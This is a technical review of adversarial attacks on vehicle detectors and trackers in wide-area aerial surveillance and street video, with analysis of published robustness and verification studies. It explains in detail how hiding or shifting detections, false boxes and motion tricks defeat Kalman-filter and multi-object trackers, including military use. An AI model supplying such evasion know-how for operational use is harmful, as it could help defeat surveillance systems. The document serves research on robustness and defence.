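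The desert videos show a moving vehicle throughout, but the patches did not work, so there was no run of missed detections to measure. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the effect on tracking by assuming that a patch hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, that the video has 30 frames a second and that errors in different frames are independent. The detector would then find the vehicle about once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a good algorithm to reconstruct its path.

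That conclusion depends on the frame rate and on errors being independent from frame to frame. At 1.25 frames a second, 100 frames take 80 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than a kilometre. Errors in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, because the patch's angle, lighting and apparent size change gradually. None of the physical trials tested this with a tracker.

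### What is known about use outside trials

Zhang and colleagues assessed whether an opponent could use such attacks against the US military. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, mainly for physical reasons. An opponent cannot control the camera's height or angle, and they estimate that a patch visible from operational distances might have to be as large as a football field. A patch that size would suit only stationary or semi-permanent targets.

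The estimate is plausible for a patch that needs all of its original detail. At half a metre per pixel, a pattern 160 pixels wide would measure 80 metres. But the size depends on the lens as well as the distance, because a longer lens puts more pixels on the same vehicle. The side-street trial also suggests that a pattern designed for a car roof can work with far less detail. If the detector saw the street at the scale of its training images, the roof patch covered only about eight by six pixels. RAND's argument is therefore stronger for wide-area imagery, where the same patch would cover about two pixels by two, than for low-flying drones.

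Keeping the detector secret gave little protection in RAND's digital test. On a set of small everyday images, an attacker with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 per cent. These attacks altered the pixel values directly, so the test shows how well an attack can transfer once it reaches the network, but not whether a printed attack would reach it. The assessment also leaves out decoys, although a false detection in the right place can pull a tracker off its target.

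In a US Army laboratory study, *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra physically altered the appearance of 1:35 plastic models of two armoured vehicles. They photographed the models with a smartphone, not an aerial camera, and ran the pictures through a network that assigns one label to each image.

In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty) that Russian military vehicles in the war in Ukraine had appeared with vivid stripes, apparently to confuse the AI systems of Ukrainian drones. The stripes resemble dazzle camouflage from the First World War. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint may be more effective than many people realise because it puts the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the detector's training images.

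Dazzle paint is designed without calculation against a network, unlike an adversarial pattern, and any effect it has on a detector comes from being unfamiliar. Random textures, also made without such calculation, hid 16 to 20 per cent of cars in the more realistic of the two renderers used for the overhead images described earlier. The paint's advantage may not last, since the detector's operator can photograph striped trucks and add them to the training data. Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly.

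The drones' operators may also recognise a striped truck that the software misses. *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026), an article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, reports that many people doubt the tactic because humans still take part in the key decisions. Bold stripes may even make a truck easier for a person to spot.

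## Tests of a complete wide-area tracking system

Two published studies test attacks on a complete WAMI system, from the altered image to the finished track. Both use the WPAFB 2009 video, Zhou and Maskell's detector and a Kalman filter that follows one vehicle. Sun and colleagues altered a few consecutive frames and observed the effect on the track. Huang and colleagues listed every track that an attacker could produce by hiding detections in certain frames, and estimated the size of the image change each would require. The studies share several authors, including Yifan Zhou, one of the detector's developers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

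### Attacking one to four frames in a row

Sun and colleagues produced their altered images with DeepConcolic, a program for testing neural networks. It adapts concolic testing, an established way of finding bugs in ordinary software. A concolic tester runs a program on one input, then treats the input values as unknowns in a set of equations and solves them for a new input that makes the program follow a different execution path.

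DeepConcolic (Sun, Wu and colleagues, *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) does much the same with neurons in place of program paths. It starts from a requirement that no test image meets yet, such as activating a particular neuron. It picks the image that comes closest to meeting it and calculates a new one that does. Finally, it looks for pairs of nearly identical images that the network labels differently.

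The requirement used to test the vehicle tracker came from the certification of aircraft and car software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome. In the neural network version, the decision is a group of neurons in one layer, and the conditions are the neurons that feed into it. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes calculating the new image either by linear programming, which minimises the difference from the current image, or by gradient search if the network is too large for linear programming.

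The tracking tests used DeepConcolic to generate altered images in which the network misses a vehicle. DeepConcolic analyzes only the network, not the tracker, so it does not search for the misses that would harm tracking most. If its images fail to disrupt a track, an attack designed to do so might still succeed. Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of network testing, like ordinary software testing, gives no guarantee.

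The researchers sampled tracks of up to 30 frames, or about 24 seconds. Because they had found the tracker most sensitive to consecutive misses, each test altered one to four successive frames, starting anywhere from frame 5 to frame 20, which gives 64 combinations per track. They call the tracker reliable on a given video if no image change below a chosen size can move the track by more than a chosen distance. They propose four measures of that distance: the sum of the gaps between the original and altered tracks, the mean gap, the largest gap, and the number of frames in which the gap exceeds a limit. They present the results as drawings of example tracks, which show how an attack can change a track, but they give no values for these measures and no count of how many attacks succeeded.

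Some of the attacked tracks left the original track and did not return, while others later rejoined it. The result also depended on when the attack happened. In one example, altering frames 5 and 6 moved the track further than altering frames 11 and 12.

The difference more probably came from the scene, for instance from another vehicle close by or a bend in the road, than from high uncertainty in the filter because it had only just started at frame 5. If the detector found the car in the first few frames, the published settings imply that the filter's uncertainty was almost as low at frame 5 as at frame 11. The gate has a radius of 73 pixels in the first frame after the start, then 38, 23, 19 and 18 pixels in the next four, and it settles at 17.

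### Why three altered frames can do less harm than two

In another example, altering frames 9 and 10 moved the track further than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the parts of the system other than the networks, but they do not work out how that uncertainty would produce this result in the filter. The Kalman equations show one way this can happen.

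In the earlier case, a neighbour drives alongside the tracked car, 7 pixels away. After the network misses the tracked car in frame 9, the prediction for frame 10 falls almost exactly on the neighbour. The network misses the tracked car again in frame 10, and the prediction for frame 11 is then 9.4 pixels from the tracked car and 2.4 pixels from the neighbour. If the attack stops after frame 10, the detector finds both cars in frame 11, but the tracker stays with the neighbour because it is nearer to the prediction.

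Suppose the attacker also alters frame 11, and this time the network misses the neighbour. The tracked car is then the only detection nearby. It is 9.4 pixels from the predicted position, well inside the 17-pixel gate, so the tracker assigns it to the track. The next prediction is 2.3 pixels from the tracked car and nearly 5 from the neighbour, so the track returns to the right vehicle and the third alteration cancels the effect of the first two.

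An extra altered frame therefore helps the attacker only if it hides the vehicle the tracker is currently following, which after a successful attack is no longer the original car. DeepConcolic cannot account for this because it has no information about which vehicle the tracker is following. An altered frame may also affect later detections, since it becomes part of the background image and of the classification network's input. Without the list of detections in each frame, nobody can tell which of these effects produced the published example.

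### From one track to a tree of tracks

Huang and colleagues replaced sampling with formal verification, which checks by exhaustive calculation whether a system has a precisely defined property. Their first paper on the subject, *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (2020), covered only robustness. The fuller study also covered resilience. It first appeared in 2020, and the final version was published in *Neurocomputing* in April 2024.

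The method works because the tracker can choose only from a short list of detections in each frame. The search starts from the filter's state just before the attack, including its estimated position, velocity and uncertainty. For the first attacked frame, the program lists the detections near the predicted position. It creates one branch for each detection that the attacker could make the tracker accept, and another for the case in which no detection remains. Each branch gives the filter a different state, with its own prediction and gate, so the list of detections for the next frame can differ between branches. After the last attacked frame, the program runs every branch to the end of the track with all detections restored.

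Formally, the tree is a labelled transition system, a set of states joined by possible steps. Huang and colleagues extend the standard form by giving each step a payoff, their term for the size of the image perturbation needed to cause it. They also order the steps from each state, because the attacker has to hide the nearer detections before the tracker will use one further away.

In one scene with an attack on frames 5 and 6, hiding the three nearest detections had an attack cost of 10.47. Hiding a fourth raised the cost to 20.58 but moved the track only a little further. Huang and colleagues regard this as evidence of robustness, since even the furthest of these detections lay inside the gate. This argument is weak because a wrong detection inside the gate can still make the tracker lose the car, especially after a miss.

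The test in which a track jumped to the opposite lane provides better evidence. The attack was made on frame 8 and had a cost value of 6.49. By frame 12, the tracker was following the original car again.

### Robustness and resilience as optimisation problems

Let $\rho$ be the track without an attack and $\tilde\rho$ the track with one. In frame $k$, the distance between the filter's states in the two runs is $d_k$, which is mainly the gap in position, in pixels. The frames run from 0 to $e$, and $\varphi(\tilde\rho)$ is the total perturbation cost of the attack. To measure robustness, the program looks for the cheapest attack that pushes the total deviation over a limit:

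$$\min_{\tilde\rho}\ \varphi(\tilde\rho)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{k=0}^{e}d_k>\epsilon_{\text{robustness}}.$$

The higher this minimum, the more the attacker has to change the images before the tracker fails. For resilience, the program considers only the tracks that are still off course in the last frame, and finds the one that strayed least:

$$\min_{\tilde\rho}\ \max_k d_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d_e>\epsilon_{\text{resilience}}.$$

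A high value here means that the tracker recovers even from large errors. The cost of the attack plays no part in this definition.

A track can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two tracks, for which the limit applies to the deviation in each frame instead of the total. One track is robust because its deviation stays below the limit throughout, but it is not resilient because the deviation is still growing when the sequence ends. The other exceeds the limit at frame 9, so it is not robust, but it is resilient because it then returns to the original track.

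Both definitions compare the attacked track with the tracker's output on unaltered images, not with the car's true path. If the tracker was following the wrong vehicle before the attack, continuing to follow it would count as a success.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case as the problem grows. A proposed attack on the tracker is easy to check because the program only has to add up the costs, run the filter through the frames and compare the deviation with the limit.

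To prove that finding the cheapest attack is hard, Huang and colleagues show that a method for doing so would also solve the knapsack problem, which computer scientists already know to be NP-complete. In the version they use, a buyer chooses from a list of items, each with a price $v_i$ and a capacity $g_i$, and wants the lowest total price for a total capacity above $W$:

$$\min\sum_i v_ic_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i g_ic_i>W,\qquad c_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

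Each item becomes a frame. Attacking frame $i$ takes effort $v_i$ and adds a deviation of $g_i$, and $W$ becomes the limit on total deviation. The successful attack that takes the least effort then corresponds to the set of items with the smallest total $v_i$.

Choosing the frames that add the most deviation per unit of effort does not always minimize the total effort. Suppose the deviation must exceed 90 pixels, frame A adds 100 pixels for 6 units of effort, and frame B adds 60 pixels for 3. B adds more per unit but is not enough alone, so an attacker who began with B would also have to attack A, for a total of 9 units. Attacking only A takes 6. With many frames, a program may have to compare a very large number of combinations to find the one that takes the least effort.

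The proof applies to the general class of systems, in which costs and deviations can take any values. In a real tracker, the deviation in each frame depends on earlier frames, so particular scenes may be easier or harder than the knapsack problem.

The argument for resilience is less convincing. The 2020 version of the paper proves NP-completeness only for robustness. In the revised version, Huang and colleagues extend the claim to resilience because its definition contains a minimum and a maximum, and problems of that form are hard in general. But a class with hard members can also contain easy ones, so showing that a particular problem is hard requires converting a known hard problem into it, as they did for robustness. Here the maximum runs over at most 20 frames, which a computer can compare immediately.

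In practice, the size of the search tree limits how many frames an attack can cover. If the attacker could force five different outcomes in every frame, there would be 125 possible tracks after three frames and 625 after four. The program stores each state to avoid calculating it twice, but its running time is proportional to the number of states, which still multiplies with every attacked frame. The search is manageable for attacks on a few frames, and Huang and colleagues ran it offline, on recorded video.

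### One scene with 17 possible tracks

Huang and colleagues publish complete figures for one scene. The track has 20 frames, numbered 0 to 19, and the attacker may hide detections in frames 6, 7 and 8. The search found 17 possible tracks, including the original. Huang and colleagues set the robustness limit at a total deviation of 120 pixels, which averages 6 pixels (3 metres) per frame. They count a track as having returned if it deviates by no more than 1 pixel in the last frame.

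The table lists the tracks by cost and keeps the paper's numbering. All deviations are in pixels.

| Track | Cost | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Original track |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Within limit, returns |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | Over limit, lost |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | Within limit, returns |
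| 8 | 10.62 | 20.54 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Within limit, returns |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | Over limit, lost |
| 14 | 11.72 | 38.89 | 22.83 | 0.01 | Within limit, returns |
| 17 | 11.82 | 2430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | Over limit, lost |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | Over limit, returns |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 | Over limit, lost |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | Within limit, returns |
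| 7 | 13.27 | 50.95 | 29.91 | 0.01 | Within limit, returns |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 | Within limit, returns |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | Within limit, returns |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | Over limit, returns |
| 4 | 20.15 | 5447.39 | 936.97 | 936.97 | Over limit, lost |
| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | Over limit, lost |

Eight of the 16 attacked tracks exceed the robustness limit, and six of those never return to the original track. Track 5 is resilient but not robust. Its total deviation of 138.59 is over the limit, and it strays by up to 30.51 pixels, or about 15 metres, but in the last frame it is within 0.06 pixels of the original. Track 6 also exceeds the limit and recovers, but it deviates less.

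The damage from an attack depends on which detections it hides, and the size of the image change is a poor predictor of it. The changes for tracks 6, 15 and 3 are nearly equal, at 12.56, 12.61 and 12.63. One track exceeds the limit and returns, one loses the car for good and ends up almost half a kilometre away, and one is unharmed, never more than 4.42 pixels off.

The six lost tracks end at only three distances from the original track, about 54, 210 and 937 pixels, so different attacks probably led the tracker to the same wrong vehicles. In tracks 1 and 11, the totals are too large for a gap that grew steadily until the last frame, so the gap must have widened early and then levelled off. That fits a vehicle about 27 metres away, driving in roughly the same direction at a similar speed. If so, the failure that took the least effort to cause in this scene is the kind that the filter's equations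 make most likely in traffic.

In tracks 4, 15 and 16, the gap between the track and the original car reached 937 pixels within about eleven seconds of the start of the attack. One car would have to drive at about 150 kilometres an hour to cover that distance in that time, so the track and the original car were probably heading in different directions.

The costs also suggest that this scene has the same surprising result as Sun and colleagues' example. Track 10 has a cost of 3.10, track 11 has a cost of 6.81, and the cost of track 9 is exactly their sum. Tracks 2 and 3 also differ in cost by 6.81, as do tracks 13 and 14. Most likely, 6.81 is the cost of hiding the same detection or detections in one particular frame. If so, hiding only those makes the tracker lose the car, but hiding them after carrying out the attack of track 10, 3 or 14 produces track 9, 2 or 13 respectively, all of which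 return to the car.

Other limits would change some of these results but not the most important ones. With a robustness limit of 140, tracks 5 and 6 would pass, and with a limit of 100, tracks 2 and 9 would fail. The smallest perturbation that causes a failure would still be 6.81 at any limit from about 25 to 530. The 1-pixel resilience limit matters even less, because every track ends either within 0.07 pixels of the original or more than 50 pixels away. Once both runs use the same detections again, the difference between their filter estimates quickly shrinks.

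### Whether the safe value is a guarantee

From this table, Huang and colleagues derive a safe value of 3.10 for the attacker's total cost. They write that the total deviation is "guaranteed" to remain under 120 if the cost stays at or below that value, which is the highest cost of a harmless track below the lowest cost of a failure. This is more cautious than the table requires. No attacked track has a cost between 3.10 and 6.81, so if the costs are right, any attack with a cost below 6.81 is harmless.

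But the calculated image changes may be larger than necessary. A guarantee requires the smallest change that hides each detection. Huang and colleagues treat their calculated changes as the smallest because they use a strong attack such as DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015).

DeepFool starts from a case with an exact answer. If the network's score $f(x)$ were a plain weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the label changed where $f(x)=0$, the smallest change in the L2 norm would lead straight to that boundary. A real network is only approximately linear near any one image, so DeepFool takes a step as if it were linear:

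$$r_i=-\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

It adds $r_i$ to the image, recalculates the gradient at the new position and repeats this until the label changes. In the original experiments, the total change was increased by 2 per cent to make sure it crossed the boundary.

On the datasets Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, these changes were on average about a fifth as large as those of the gradient-sign method. They believe the results are close to the minimum but note that the method "is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". Each step follows the slope at the current point, but a nearer part of the boundary may lie in another direction. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), co-written by Xiaowei Huang and Youcheng Sun, who worked on both tracking studies, includes the same caveat.

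DeepFool therefore proves that a change of a certain size is enough to hide a detection, but not that every smaller change fails, which a guarantee requires. The smallest sufficient change for track 11 could be below 6.81, and the calculation does not rule out a value below 3.10. The numbers are still useful for estimating how hard an attack is and for comparing tracks.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses neural network verification to bound the output of a network that estimates a system's state. The bound covers every change to the input up to a given size, including changes that no attack program has found. A similar calculation for the WAMI detector could show how large a change each detection is certain to withstand. Adding those figures along each branch of the tree would give a guarantee against attacks that hide detections in the chosen frames.

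The table also gives no unit for the cost of 6.81, so it is hard to tell how much the image changes. If the cost is an L2 norm spread evenly over the 1,764 values that the classification network receives, each value changes by $6.81/\sqrt{1764}\approx0.16$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that is a sixth of a grey level, which is invisible. If they run from 0 to 1, it is equivalent to 41 grey levels out of 255, which would be more than the contrast between many cars and the road. A smaller ambiguity is that the paper's definition adds up the costs of the attacked frames, but its algorithm then divides the sum by $u-l$, the number of the last attacked frame minus that of the first. In this scene, that would halve the result.

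The corresponding value for resilience is 30.51 pixels, the largest deviation from which a track in the table recovered. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who keeps the deviation at or below this value can rely on the tracker to recover. However, a defender cannot measure the deviation during an attack, because it is the distance from the track the system would have produced without the attack. A small deviation during the attack also would not show that the track will recover. The paper's definition takes the maximum over the attacked frames, but the figures in the table evidently cover the whole track, since five of the six lost tracks are furthest away in the last frame, eleven frames after the attack. They may have been well within 30.51 pixels during the attack.

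All these values describe one car in one scene, with attacks on three particular frames. Huang and colleagues also tested attacks starting between frames 4 and 12, but they publish a full list of tracks only for this case. Tracking failures could be easier to cause from a different starting frame, and might be impossible to cause for a car with no other vehicle nearby. They also tested two changes to the tracker in the same scene, which are discussed later with the defences.

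### What the attackers in these tests could not do

Both studies consider attacks that hide a vehicle's detections. The tracker may then follow a detection of a real vehicle nearby, so the attacker can move the track only to another detected vehicle. This makes it fairly hard to divert the track of a lone car on an empty road.

An attacker who could also make the detector report a vehicle that isn't there would not depend on the traffic, since one well-placed false detection after a few misses can make the tracker lose the car even on an empty road. Each possible position of the false vehicle would need its own branch in the tree, so the list of outcomes would no longer be short. The easiest failure could also take less effort than any in the table. Neither study measures the effort needed to create a false vehicle, so nobody knows how the two kinds of attack compare in this system.

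The search also treats the frames as separate. As published, the algorithm works through lists of detections and never reruns the detector on the altered images. The results for the 17 tracks therefore exclude any effect of an altered frame on later detections. Such effects could make an attack easier, if one altered frame hides a car twice, or make it fail, if the alteration reveals a vehicle that the attacker meant to hide.

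### Later work

No other group appears to have repeated or extended either study on wide-area imagery. Huang and colleagues mention one attempt to model wide-area tracking systems with probabilities, but it includes no experiments.

The closest later work deals with other vehicles and cameras. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) models the effect of an attack on a robot's camera as missed measurements in a Kalman filter. Like the WAMI tracker, its filter uses the detection with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. According to the paper, sporadic and false measurements do not follow the Gaussian noise that the standard filter assumes, which can make the filter unstable. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) examines whether a Kalman filter softens attacks on the detector in driving video. Its attack raises the detector's confidence in all objects and shrinks their boxes, which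 produces extra detections, a kind of error that the WAMI studies leave out. But cars fill far more pixels in driving video than in wide-area imagery.

The newer WAMI detectors also seem to be untested. The tree search would not work in its present form on HM-Net, by Motorcu and colleagues, because that network takes its own previous map of detections as input. Hiding a car in one frame changes the network's input for the next, so the program would have to run the detector again on every branch.

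## Attacks on multi-object trackers in road, drone and satellite video

Researchers have tested most tracker attacks on street-level video, where people and cars fill hundreds or thousands of pixels and frames arrive at least ten times a second. Wide-area video has about one frame a second, cars that look almost the same and many vehicles close together. These differences can make an attack easier, harder or impossible in wide-area video.

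These trackers also follow every object at once, unlike the single-vehicle filter in the WAMI tests. SORT, the simplest of them, uses a Kalman filter to predict a box for each track. It compares every prediction with every new detection by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs predictions with detections so that the total IoU is as high as possible. ByteTrack also uses low-confidence detections, and OC-SORT refines the motion estimate. Deep SORT and StrongSORT add a network that describes each object's appearance as a list of numbers, so that the tracker can recognise the object again.

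### How researchers score a tracker

Three measures appear in most of these studies:

$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\text{FN}+\text{FP}+\text{IDSW}}{\text{GT}},\qquad \text{IDF1}=\frac{2\,\text{IDTP}}{2\,\text{IDTP}+\text{IDFP}+\text{IDFN}},\qquad \text{HOTA}_\alpha=\sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha\,\text{AssA}_\alpha}.$$

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true boxes (GT) over the whole video. The errors are missed boxes (FN), false boxes (FP) and identity switches (IDSW), which occur when a real object's track number changes.

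The identification F1 score (IDF1) pairs each real object with at most one track for the entire video. IDTP is the number of boxes that are correct under this pairing, IDFP is the number of remaining tracker boxes, and IDFN is the number of remaining true boxes.

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) combines detection accuracy (DetA) and association accuracy (AssA). DetA is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct, missed and false boxes. AssA compares the predicted track of each correct box with the track of the real object. It divides the number of boxes the two tracks share by the number in either track, counting shared boxes once, and averages the result over all correct boxes. The final HOTA score is averaged over several values of $\alpha$, the minimum overlap a box needs to count as correct.

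Suppose two cars are visible for ten frames, giving 20 true boxes, and the tracker's boxes fit them exactly. If the two tracks swap cars halfway through, MOTA counts only two errors. If the tracker instead follows both cars perfectly but reports six phantom vehicles in every frame, it makes 60 errors, and MOTA is $1-60/20=-2$, or −200 per cent.

| Tracker output | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
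| Both cars tracked correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The two tracks swap cars halfway | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Both cars tracked correctly, plus six phantoms per frame | −200% | 40% | 50% |

An operator who wants to know where a particular car went would much prefer the output in the last row, although it scores lowest on all three measures. MOTA has no lower limit, so a very negative value mainly indicates many phantoms.

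### Flooding the tracker with false objects

*Adversarial Tracking*, by Wu, Chan and colleagues, tests whether a tracker's motion model can compensate for an attack aimed only at the detector. The researchers recorded driving scenes on seven maps in the CARLA driving simulator and combined the YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 detectors with the SORT, Deep SORT, StrongSORT and OC-SORT trackers.

With YOLOv3, an attack computed separately for each image lowered HOTA from 53–56 to 15–17 per cent. With YOLOv4, HOTA under attack was higher, at 25–27 per cent. Scores under attack therefore varied by about two points between trackers and about ten between detectors. Neither the Kalman filter nor the appearance network gave much protection.

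The lowest MOTA was −772.6 per cent. Missed boxes and identity switches together cannot exceed the number of true boxes, so the tracker must have reported at least 7.7 false boxes for each true one. With that many false boxes, HOTA could not exceed about a third even if every real vehicle kept its own track. The output was full of false tracks, but these scores are not enough to work out how often the tracker lost a real vehicle.

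The attack also needed time to build up. Wu and colleagues adjusted the perturbation slightly once per frame and carried it over to the next, for 300 frames. The early frames had few false boxes, and the tracks in them changed little. More adjustments per frame would make the attack stronger.

They also computed one fixed pattern for all frames, which was generally weaker. Most of the false detections it produced were classified as birds by YOLOv3 and as chairs by YOLOv4. A system that tracks only vehicles would discard them, so this result overstates the danger to traffic surveillance, although an attacker could presumably design a pattern that produces false cars instead.

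Scattered phantom detections should do less harm to the single-vehicle WAMI tracker, because a phantom matters mainly when it appears near the tracker's predicted position while the detector misses the car. Flooding the whole image with phantoms is an inefficient way to make both happen at once.

### Giving a track the wrong velocity

The attack by Jia and colleagues erases the car's box in the attacked frame and adds a similar one, shifted as far as the tracker's matching rule allows. The Kalman filter treats the shift as motion and predicts that the car will keep moving in the wrong direction. When the detector finds the real car again, it may be too far from the predicted position to match.

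The effect of a successful attack depends on when the tracker deletes old tracks and starts new ones. Jia and colleagues followed a recommendation to delete a track after two seconds without a detection (60 frames at 30 frames a second) and to start a new one after 0.2 seconds of steady detections (6 frames). With these settings, the old track continues in the wrong direction for up to two seconds after the attack, and the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds.

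They tested the attack on stored dashcam video, using a YOLOv3 detector and 20 clips chosen by hand from 100 random ones. On average, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, whereas hiding the car for three frames succeeded at most a quarter of the time. One frame was enough in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections. Pulling a parked car's track into the road took fewer frames than pushing a moving car's track out of it, because the false motion differed more from the car's motion relative to the camera.

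An attacker who relies only on hiding a car would have to hide it for 60 frames in a row to be certain of erasing its track. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at more than 98 per cent, since a single detection in those 60 frames would preserve the track. But missed detections can cluster in consecutive frames, so a patch with a much lower overall success rate could also hide a car for that long.

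The advantage over hiding nearly disappears at wide-area frame rates. At 1.25 frames a second, a tracker with the same two-second deletion rule would drop a car after three missed detections. The fifth of a second required to start a track is shorter than the gap between frames, so a single false detection would start one. An operator would have to set both limits in frames instead of seconds, and would then take longer to notice that a car had disappeared.

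The shifted detection would still work against the filter used in the WAMI tests. Suppose the detector misses the real car two frames in a row and instead reports a vehicle 10 pixels (5 metres) to the same side of each prediction. With the published settings, the next prediction is 24 pixels from the real car, outside the gate's 17-pixel radius, so the tracker loses the car. After only one such frame, the error would be 10 pixels and the tracker would normally recover. The attack needs about as many frames as in road video, but at this frame rate they take more than a second, during which the car moves about 20 metres.

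This attack also requires more precision than hiding a car. A printed patch would have to suppress the car's own box and produce another at the right distance. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) note in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that the same group later questioned whether a patch could do both at once.

### Surrounding each object with false boxes

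*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) causes identity switches without calculating how the tracker will respond. It erases each real box and puts four slightly smaller boxes around its position. One of these continues the original track, and the others start new tracks. When the real box returns, the tracker may match it to any of the four tracks. If each is equally likely, the object ends up with a new identity three times out of four.

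The researchers tested the attack on two pedestrian video datasets, MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20. They had full knowledge of the detector but treated the matching step as unknown. They changed pixel values by at most 4 grey levels, or 8 for CenterTrack, which has no Kalman filter. The table gives the percentage of identities that had switched shortly after the attack, first for MOT17 and then for MOT20.

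| Tracker | Frames attacked | Hiding only | Shifted box | Four false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterTrack | 1 | 1.1 / 0.6 | 25.1 / 37.1 | 74.4 / 75.1 |
| ByteTrack | 3 | 3.5 / 0.4 | 68.2 / 58.0 | 85.0 / 88.6 |
| SORT | 3 | 4.0 / 0.8 | 68.0 / 58.9 | 78.3 / 87.6 |

The CenterTrack results are very close to three in four. For the two trackers with Kalman filters, the shifted-box attack was less effective in crowded scenes, while the four-box attack was more effective. Shifting each person's box requires its own precise change to the image, and these changes interfere with one another in a crowd, whereas the four-box attack tolerates more error.

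A small difference in the matching rule can defeat the attack. When Zhou and colleagues made the false boxes much smaller and moved them further out, 95 per cent of identities switched in ByteTrack but only 12 per cent in SORT. SORT requires an IoU of at least 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ByteTrack, so it did not match most of the small boxes. An attacker who does not know this threshold has to compromise on the boxes' size and position, as the researchers did for the results in the table.

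In wide-area video, the false boxes would be too close together. By default, the attack shifts them by a fifth of the object's width and height, or about two pixels for a car ten pixels long. The network that separates vehicles in heavy traffic reports positions on a grid of 3×3-pixel cells, so it could hardly produce four separate detections at that spacing. The single-vehicle WAMI tracker also starts no new tracks that could compete for the car. A multi-vehicle tracker does, and an attacker might get a similar effect against it by spreading the detections over a larger area, but nobody has measured this.

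Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to printed patches in *PapMOT*. The patch lowers the detector's confidence in the person carrying it and makes it draw a false box of similar size in nearly the same place. The tracker may then give the person's identity to the false box. They tested the patches in pedestrian and road video on two trackers, ByteTrack and FairMOT, the second of which finds and identifies objects with a single network. They report that patches printed on foam boards also worked in real scenes. A car roof in wide-area imagery covers too few pixels for such a pattern, but the method could be practical in video from a low drone.

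### Exchanging stored appearances

A tracker that recognises objects by appearance can recover from errors in position, but an attacker can also target its record of past appearances. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) exploits moments when two people cross paths, altering their apparent similarity and position so that the tracker mistakes one for the other.

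*BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the bank of appearance features that trackers such as Deep SORT keep for each track. These trackers match objects by appearance first and use box overlap only for those that remain unmatched. The attack alters five frames. In the first three, it makes two people look unfamiliar to the tracker or like each other, while their positions still keep them in the right tracks, so the tracker stores misleading features in both banks. In the last two, it uses those features to make the tracker swap the two identities. The tracker then stores each person's true features in the other's bank, and the swap persists after the attack stops.

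The attack produces no false boxes and moves no real ones, so counting detections would not reveal it. It lowered IDF1 by 14 to 27 points across three trackers and two datasets. Without the last two altered frames, IDF1 for Deep SORT on MOT17 fell by about 2 points instead of 22.

Shin and colleagues also found that a wider gate weakens attacks that move boxes, because the real object still falls inside the gate after the attack. With the gate at its widest, F&F lowered StrongSORT's IDF1 on MOT17 by only 1.2 points. It still lowered Deep SORT's IDF1 on MOT20 by 19.8 points, so widening the gate does not work for every tracker. The comparison also favours BankTweak, which becomes more effective as the gate widens.

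A wider gate could worsen tracking in wide-area video. Street-level trackers can use one because appearance helps them choose among the candidates inside it. The WAMI filter chooses by distance alone, and a larger gate after a miss mostly adds other cars that it might follow. BankTweak would not work against this filter, which stores no appearance data. Sharper colour cameras would let operators add appearance matching, which should reduce ordinary confusion between neighbouring cars but would also make this kind of attack possible.

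### Confusing a tracker through motion alone

Wang and colleagues do not alter the image at all. In their attack, one person or vehicle moves close to another and changes speed abruptly, so that the tracker exchanges their identities. Let $d(a,T_b)$ be the distance between the detection of object $a$ and the predicted position of track $b$. A tracker that minimises the total distance swaps the two objects when

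$$d(a,T_b)+d(b,T_a)<d(a,T_a)+d(b,T_b).$$

The attacker controls only its own motion, but that affects both where it is and where the tracker predicts it will be next. If it brakes suddenly, the predicted position will be ahead of it and may overlap the other object.

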